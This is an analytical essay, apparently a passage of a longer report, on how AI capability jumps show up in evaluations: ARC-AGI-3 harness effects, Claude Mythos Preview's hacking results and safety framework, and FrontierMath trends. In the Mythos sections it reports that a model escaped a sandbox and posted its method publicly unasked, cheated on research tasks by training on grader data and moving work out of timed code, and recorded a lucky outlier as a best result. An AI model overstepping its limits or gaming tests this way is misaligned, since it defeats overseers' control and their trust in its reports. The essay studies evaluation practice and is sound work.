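The models scored close to zero in May, but they were not failing at everything. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is based on 160 replays. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level because of that belief. GPT-5.5 came up with the right idea more often but kept switching between theories, comparing one game to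 Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

To score well, a model has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan. Weakness in any one of these can keep its score near zero. The replays showed that models already had some of these abilities, which was not visible from the scores. For the same reason, testers looking for a dangerous ability should read failed attempts, not just count them.

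### Two settings and an unchanged model

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. After examining Sol's attempts at the puzzle games, OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

One problem was that the standard harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. Without it, Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With *retained reasoning*, the earlier reasoning stays in the conversation.

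The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 full grids fit into that space, and some levels take a person about 50 moves. A model could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before reaching the end. With *compaction*, the model instead summarises the older part of the conversation and continues from the summary.

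With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. It did less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for the two settings, so it's unclear which contributed more.

### How much came from the new model

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The results, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, make it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

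| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

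At maximum effort on the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the new model added about 55 points. Switching Astra to the provider adapter at the same effort added another 36. Measured in points, about 60% of the gain came from the new model and about 40% from the change of harness.

As with ImageNet's error rates, though, raw points are a doubtful measure near the top of the scale. The new model cut the share of points lost from 92.2% to 37.3%, a factor of two and a half. The adapter then cut it to 1.4%, a factor of 27. Neither change would have been enough alone. Sol reached only 38% with the same two features, even on the easier public games.

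When Astra launched, the technology news site TNW compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later corrected this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an increase TNW still called enormous.

In the bottom row of the table, with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. If that setting switches private reasoning off, the adapter had none to retain, and most of the gain in that row would have to come from how it handles a long conversation.

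On the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize gives no explanation. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

At high effort, the adapter also cost less than half as much as the standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.7 times as fast. Even so, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

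### The expectation that people would stay more efficient

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. This was a reasonable guess at the time. The winner of a small preview competition in August 2025 was a network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried as many of them as possible. It scored 12.58%, far more than language models scored the following spring, but this kind of exploration takes many moves.

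At maximum effort on the provider adapter, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks the expectation holds only for brute-force programs. Strong language models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Astra's notes were denser and more precise than other models' notes.

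OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. This is true of its 99.9% score with the provider adapter, but not of its score with the standard harness. ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not claim that Astra was generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize wanted to measure how a model copes with something new, without help from people who already know what is coming. Its main evidence that a harness can provide such help was an experiment from before the launch. Researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3*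 concludes that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

A shared harness also lets readers compare companies on equal terms. ARC Prize adds that a generally intelligent system should manage with simple notes anyway.

OpenAI answers that the standard harness is not a neutral test of its models. The company trains them to keep their reasoning and uses the same two settings in its own products, so a test without those settings measures a system that hardly anyone uses. The settings also contain no knowledge of the games, unlike a harness built for those games.

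Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize has since published results for both harnesses.

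The choice of harness can change which company appears to be ahead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness. Astra scored 100% on the provider adapter. ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.7%, presumably also on the adapter, though it doesn't name the harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on the adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness.

Scores also depend on which set of games was used. The Decoder's headline compares 38.3% for Sol with 30.2% for Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

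Both sides have a good case because they are asking different questions. The standard harness is better for ranking models on their own, though it can put some of them at a disadvantage. The provider adapter is clearly better for finding out what customers can do with a model, but even its results can greatly underestimate this.

### What outsiders achieved with the same models

OpenAI released Sol on 9 July. Before the end of the month, a group of researchers had raised its score on the public games to 95.35% without changing the model. Their harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes a model work somewhat like a physicist:

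1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far and corrects it.
4. It uses the program to plan its next moves.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
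| Schema, the harness of Zeng and colleagues | 95.35% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while building the harness. But neither advantage seems likely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, together reached about 99% in the same way. On the standard harness, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games.

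Simpler software worked with a stronger model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Claude Opus 5 on the 25 public games with a general toolkit for building AI agents. The harness saved every grid and move to a text file that the model could search. The model could also write programs, and it wrote 734. The toolkit is general, but this setup borrowed its way of storing the history from PRO-LONG, a harness other researchers had tested on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 finished every level.

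Memory and programming tools do not guarantee a high score. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness that offered both, but it scored only 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The quality of the harness and the strength of the model both mattered.

By December people could get high scores without a commercial model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an openly available Chinese model, compressed to run on a single GPU without internet access. The agents saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs to files, and one entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winning team scored 72.56% in the final ranking.

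### What a weak harness hides in a danger test

Suppose these games measured a dangerous ability, and a company had set an alert threshold at 20% on the public games and a red line at 60%. Sol would have scored 13.3% on the standard harness and been judged safe. Within three weeks of its release, outsiders would have raised its score far above the red line. Testing new models more often would not have helped, because the model had not changed.

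ARC Prize's main objection to specialised harnesses also matters much less here. The Duke harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another is poor evidence of general intelligence, but a criminal who wants to break into one system doesn't need a harness that works on every system. A capable attacker would use a harness that experts built for that one purpose.

It could still overstate the danger from amateurs, who might be unable to build the software themselves. But they wouldn't have to build it if someone shared it. Strands Agents published its code, and the ARC competition requires winners to publish theirs.

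A company can't try every harness someone might invent, so elicitation rules in safety frameworks have to specify how hard it must try. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it should at least use the memory features it sells to customers, which raised Astra's score and lowered the cost. It should also track what outsiders achieve with its previous model. In July, Sol needed an elaborate harness to score 95% on the public games. By September, with two ordinary settings and no programming tools, Astra could score higher than that on harder games.

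## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability under an existing safety framework

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

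Unlike the ability to solve puzzles or video games, the ability to break into computers is dangerous in itself. Anthropic had a safety framework in force when this ability jumped in Claude Mythos Preview, but the framework had no red line for hacking. It did have one for automating AI research, but Anthropic's tests for that ability no longer gave any reassurance.

### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

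Anthropic's usual hacking tests were of little use by then. Many imitate *capture-the-flag* competitions, in which players break into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them all every time. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

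Anthropic therefore relied more on real software. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker Mozilla has since fixed, but had turned them into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a test of 250 attempts, leaving out some of the browser's normal protections, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so the score partly reflects how exploitable they were. With those two flaws removed, the model still did better than its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

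Another incident involved an early version that staff were already using. In one test, it was told to escape from a restricted computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic's programme for outside users, Project Glasswing, lets partners use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors them for signs of misuse, such as writing self-spreading programs, but doesn't automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

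### Was hacking a red line?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five days before the announcement. It has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons;
- helping expert-backed teams to produce new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19;
- having enough access and independence, for example inside an AI company, to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
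- replacing large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speeding up their work.

None of these is about hacking. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says its policy did not require it to withhold the model.

Anthropic does, however, cover hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers of ability. Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these include the risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. But Anthropic presents the restriction on Mythos Preview as its own choice, based on what the model could do.

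This flexibility let Anthropic respond to evidence of a capability its policy had no threshold for, and choose a response that put the model to defensive use. But it also meant outsiders had no commitment to hold the company to. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without crossing any line in its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, has had a threshold for hacking since 2024.

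Written thresholds also leave room for interpretation. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people developing new weapons, simply by making them more productive. The company interpreted the threshold as closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and judged that the model fell short of that. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May.

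### The British attack simulations

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag challenges 73% of the time. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack usually requires many steps in the right order. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

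The best completion rate for the full attack rose from zero to 30%, but the average number of steps completed rose much less, from 16 of 32 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have had no warning from Opus 4.6's results, even though it was already getting halfway through.

The model did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute later tested the version that Glasswing partners received in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that this version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. A developer who had tested only the earlier version would have concluded that the model couldn't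 complete this attack. Models keep changing until their release, so a red line needs a test of the final version.

The simulations are easier than most real attacks in some respects. They have no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also told it to attack and gave it network access. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can take over at least small, poorly defended networks, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could probably get further.

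### Seven months ahead at exploiting flaws

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, using much the same method as for the ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, and somewhat less than the lead OpenAI's first reasoning models had over the earlier ECI trend. But it is a long time for a company that tests every few months, and for software makers who have to fix flaws before attackers find them.

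Some commentators thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found two explanations for the similar scores. Some of the comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used the April version, but on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

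The estimate of seven months depends heavily on a few benchmarks with large gains, including the institute's simulations. It doesn't include the success on Cooling Tower, because the institute hadn't published the average number of steps. Some older comparisons have also changed. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%, which nearly halves Mythos Preview's lead.

### Was it also better at finding flaws?

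To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them, partly because there is no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported in public databases, and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and with so much more searching, organisations might have found many of these flaws with older models.

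The partners' reports are mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. A startup, AISLE, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising them may be easier than finding them.

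Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its main advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. These two skills are connected because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw has shown that the flaw is real.

This resembles the pattern Grace described for intercontinental missiles, where a record jumps once the last missing ability is in place. If earlier models could already find many flaws but seldom exploit them, progress in exploitation alone could make complete attacks much more common. A developer who tracked only how well models found flaws would have had little reason for alarm.

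### The slope-ratio test

Besides its jump in hacking ability, Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend in general ability, which raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up AI research. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, models could improve faster than anyone can test them for danger.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could reach twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. That would mean two years of progress in one, which requires much more than doubling each researcher's productivity.

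To look for acceleration, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI. It uses Epoch AI's statistical method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with the public index. The test then works as follows:

1. Anthropic takes each of its models at the setting that gives the highest AECI score.
2. It drops models that did not beat the previous record.
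3. It chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint and fits a two-piece line, with one slope before the breakpoint and another after it.
4. It divides the later slope by the earlier one.
5. It does this for three breakpoints, the three models before Mythos Preview.

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The threshold for dramatic acceleration is a ratio of 2, so the choice of breakpoint alone determines whether the increase meets it.

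A little algebra shows why the ratios differ so much. Suppose progress had been steady at *r* points a year, and that a new model lands *J* points above the old line, *T* years after the breakpoint. Then

$$\text{slope ratio} \approx \frac{rT + J}{rT} = 1 + \frac{J}{rT}$$

With a jump of 6 points and an old rate of 14 points a year, the ratio is about 1.9 if the breakpoint was six months ago and about 3.6 if it was two months ago, because the same jump is spread over less time.

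Anthropic sensibly tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it first came out. The direction of the change stayed the same in these tests, but its size varied a lot. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the trend line is based on a small number of models. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

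### About five months ahead in general ability

Anthropic gave a figure that is easier to interpret in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a single line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, so its discontinuity was

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

Anthropic's 95% interval for the model's score, recalculated in June, runs from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 above. That corresponds to a lead of roughly three to nine months, not counting any error in the line.

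This range overlaps with Epoch AI's 3 to 13 months for exploiting flaws. These figures don't clearly show that Mythos Preview's hacking ability jumped further than its general ability, although hacking attracted most of the attention. A company that watches only for surprises in one dangerous field could therefore miss a general jump that affects every such field.

### Why Anthropic did not blame AI-driven research

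Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused this.

- **Human research:** Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. They said that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- **Timing:** Any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would have come from the models that helped to build it. The contribution of Mythos Preview itself would show up only in later models.
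- **Productivity:** Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculates that the overall speed-up was below two.
- **Inflated early claims:** In the first weeks of internal use, some staff credited the model with major research contributions. These turned out to be real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea.

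Outsiders cannot check the claim about human research, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of its own interviews. Anthropic calls the claim the most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the company wants to keep the advances secret. It gave external reviewers some more detail. The claim is plausible, since new human ideas caused most of the jumps from AlphaGo to Minerva.

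The timing argument is sound, but it also limits the test. If a model's effect appears only in its successors, a slope measured at the model's release cannot show whether that model is about to accelerate research. The policy covers what Anthropic observes or *expects*, and Anthropic needs other evidence to judge what to expect.

The productivity argument depends on how much a gain in productivity speeds up progress, which is hard to know. The estimated uplift is fourfold, an average of rough guesses by staff. Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. If the exponent were twice as large, the factor would be 1.7, uncomfortably close to the twofold threshold.

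### Tests that could no longer rule anything out

Anthropic once had more objective evidence from a set of research tasks, which it used to rule out that a model could automate AI research. Mythos Preview exceeded the human thresholds on nearly all of them, as had the models just before it, so Anthropic no longer counts the results as evidence of safety.

Some of the tasks still have room for higher scores. The last column of the table gives the result that Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

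| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 190× | 399× | 300× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler, hard tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |

The results in the first row depend on the harness. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 with an experimental harness and got a speed-up of 427×, more than Mythos Preview's with the standard one. As with ARC-AGI-3, a tester who used only the standard harness would have underestimated an existing model.

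Mythos Preview also cheated in ways Anthropic hadn't seen before on these tasks. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. In another, it moved the real work outside the part of the program the test timed. Anthropic could leave these attempts out of the scores, as it did, only because it had checked for them.

The decision therefore rested mainly on judgement. Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively, and the official responsible for the policy concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness.

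Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's bad work. After one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. A good researcher wouldn't do that, but the examples are weak evidence of how fast research is going. A model with poor judgement might still speed up a laboratory by doing routine work quickly. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because so many people and computers already work on the problem.

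An outside group also tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test these insights, according to an estimate based on a simpler version of the task. But the problem was unusually easy to check, and the model still drew overconfident conclusions.

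Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. The conclusion is probably right, but rule-out tests are supposed to provide much stronger assurance. Outsiders could not repeat the assessment, and the company's own staff had an interest in the result.

### Did progress really speed up?

The break appeared in Anthropic's own record and doesn't show that the whole industry accelerated. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score from any company stayed fairly close to a straight line. A developer can jump ahead of its own trend by catching up with others or by training an unusually large model. Anthropic also chose the benchmarks in its index, mostly ones its staff regularly track, and another reasonable selection could make the jump look smaller or larger.

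Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, only one point above the line and within the margin of error. If Mythos Preview had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research, one might have expected the company's next model to benefit. This is fairly weak evidence against such an acceleration, because staff had been using Mythos Preview for less than two months and Opus 4.7 was not meant to beat it.

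Claude Mythos 5, released to Glasswing partners on 9 June, was a better test because it set a new record. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an AECI score of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for Mythos Preview on the same scale. That gain of 2.38 points in nine weeks equals about 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the pace before Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as a single upward shift, after which the old trend continued.

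The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely, so the true pace over those nine weeks could have been much faster or slower. A one-off step currently fits better than lasting acceleration, though even a single step matters for a red line. In April, the slope-ratio test could not easily distinguish a step from acceleration, because the two look the same when only one model comes after the break.

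METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, also thought it was roughly on trend. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic and wanted more time and evidence to be confident.

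Even the old research tests were less precise than they had seemed. In one, a model had to speed up the training of a small language model, but the measured speed depended on which processor the test ran on. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware in June, the scores of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 rose by more than 40%. Anthropic no longer relied on the test by then, but an error of that size could have mattered a great deal when it did.

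### From restricted access to safeguards

Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which is the same model with additional safeguards that detect requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects. When the safeguards detect such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

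In nine weeks, Anthropic had gone from withholding this level of hacking ability to offering it with safeguards. The ability was still as dangerous, so public safety now depended on how well the safeguards worked. Tests by Anthropic and outside groups suggested that the safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, from July, comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and still not close to replacing its researchers. It again assessed the risk from automated research as low for the later Mythos 5.1, whose ability it describes as well below that of its human researchers and engineers.

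The threshold changed in the meantime. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, progress crosses the threshold only if it reaches twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic also clarified that a steady overall rate does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

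For example, progress from human effort might fall by half while AI tools made up the difference. Anthropic argues that the trend could then continue without runaway acceleration. That is possible, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and a steady trend would not show this. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version still has no threshold for hacking.

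## Which jumps trend forecasts caught and which they missed

Trend forecasts did best on broad measures with a long history. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year, which would have brought them level with the best humans in late 2016 or 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol slightly earlier, in March 2016. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend in general ability. Forecasts did worst on single benchmarks where scores were still close to zero, such as MATH in 2021 and ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026.

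| Case | Why it seemed far off | What changed | Share of the gain due to method | Time from low to high score | Signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Experts' guess of ten years | Neural networks that chose moves and judged positions | Large, but tied up with new hardware | 19 months from winning with a four-stone handicap to winning without one | Networks that predicted 55% of expert moves |
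| Protein structure | Little progress from 2002 to 2016 | A network trained end to end | Nearly all | 58.9 to 87.0 in two years | A sharp rise in 2018 |
| MATH | A trend in model size | Mathematical text, written-out steps, voting | About 95% | 6.9% to 50.3% in under 16 months | A public model that could already score 19.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | An argument that language models could not construct new rules | Reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning | Unknown | 18% to 75.7% in three months | Outsiders' scores of 43% and 55.5% |
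| ARC-AGI-3 | A belief that AI would need far more moves than people | A stronger model and a better harness | About 40% from the harness, the rest unknown | 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months | Partial skills in replays, and an outside harness at 95% |
| Mythos Preview | No explicit forecast | A stronger general model | Unknown | No full network takeovers to 3 in 10, in one model generation | An earlier model that completed half the steps |

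The share of the gain due to method is clearest for MATH, where model size accounts for only about 2 of the 43 points between the old record and the new one. For the three latest cases, the companies have published too little about how they trained their models for outsiders to do the same calculation.

All six cases had a warning sign that someone could have noticed, though it was seldom in the best published score. Such signs are much easier to spot in hindsight, and a fair test of them would also have to count the many promising early results that lead nowhere.

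### FrontierMath: many scores between the first and the last

The published record on MATH jumped in a single step, so it is hard to tell how suddenly ability rose. FrontierMath has a much fuller record. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model gets one point for a correct final answer, with no partial credit. The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI added 50 harder ones as Tier 4 in July 2025.

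When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, models solved less than 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years", as AI World reported. A month after the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the benchmark. Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the released version in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's score may have been higher because it used a stronger harness, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems.

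Scores on Tier 4 rose. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, but its score is for the version of the benchmark that Epoch AI released in June.

| Date | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
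| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Revised | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

Astra's score means it missed one of 41 private problems. The Chinese technology site 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports that Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

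The table seems to show a jump in April 2026, when the best score doubled in a month. To check this, it helps to look at the odds of success, meaning the number of problems solved divided by the number unsolved. Under the formula behind the ECI,

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = e^{\alpha (C - D)}$$

so if capability *C* rises steadily, the odds grow by the same factor every month. In July 2025 the best model solved 3 of 48 private problems, for odds of 3 to 45. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18, for odds of 18 to 30. The odds had grown ninefold in eight months, or about 32% a month. Continuing at that pace would have given 44% in April, 58% in June and 76% in September. The real scores were far higher.

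But Epoch AI had also fixed errors in the test. Its June audit found them in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says scores on the new version are higher across the board. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If models could get no credit for those 19, they could have earned credit on only about 30 of the 48 private problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions would be about 60% of that total.

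When the same calculation uses 30 problems, the odds grow by about 38% a month. The projections become 68% in April, 80% in June and 91% in September, while the actual scores were about 75%, 88% and 97.6%. Each score is only about three problems above its projection. FrontierMath therefore seems to have fallen mostly through fast, steady progress, and much of the apparent jump came from fixing the test. If models had been getting credit for some of the faulty problems, the correction would be smaller and more of the jump would be real.

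ARC-AGI-3 fell much faster than Tier 4. On its standard harness, the odds roughly tripled every month from March to September 2026, while the odds on Tier 4 grew about 50% a month over its whole history. The comparison is loose because the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both whether a model succeeds and how many moves it makes.

### A count that predicted the next record

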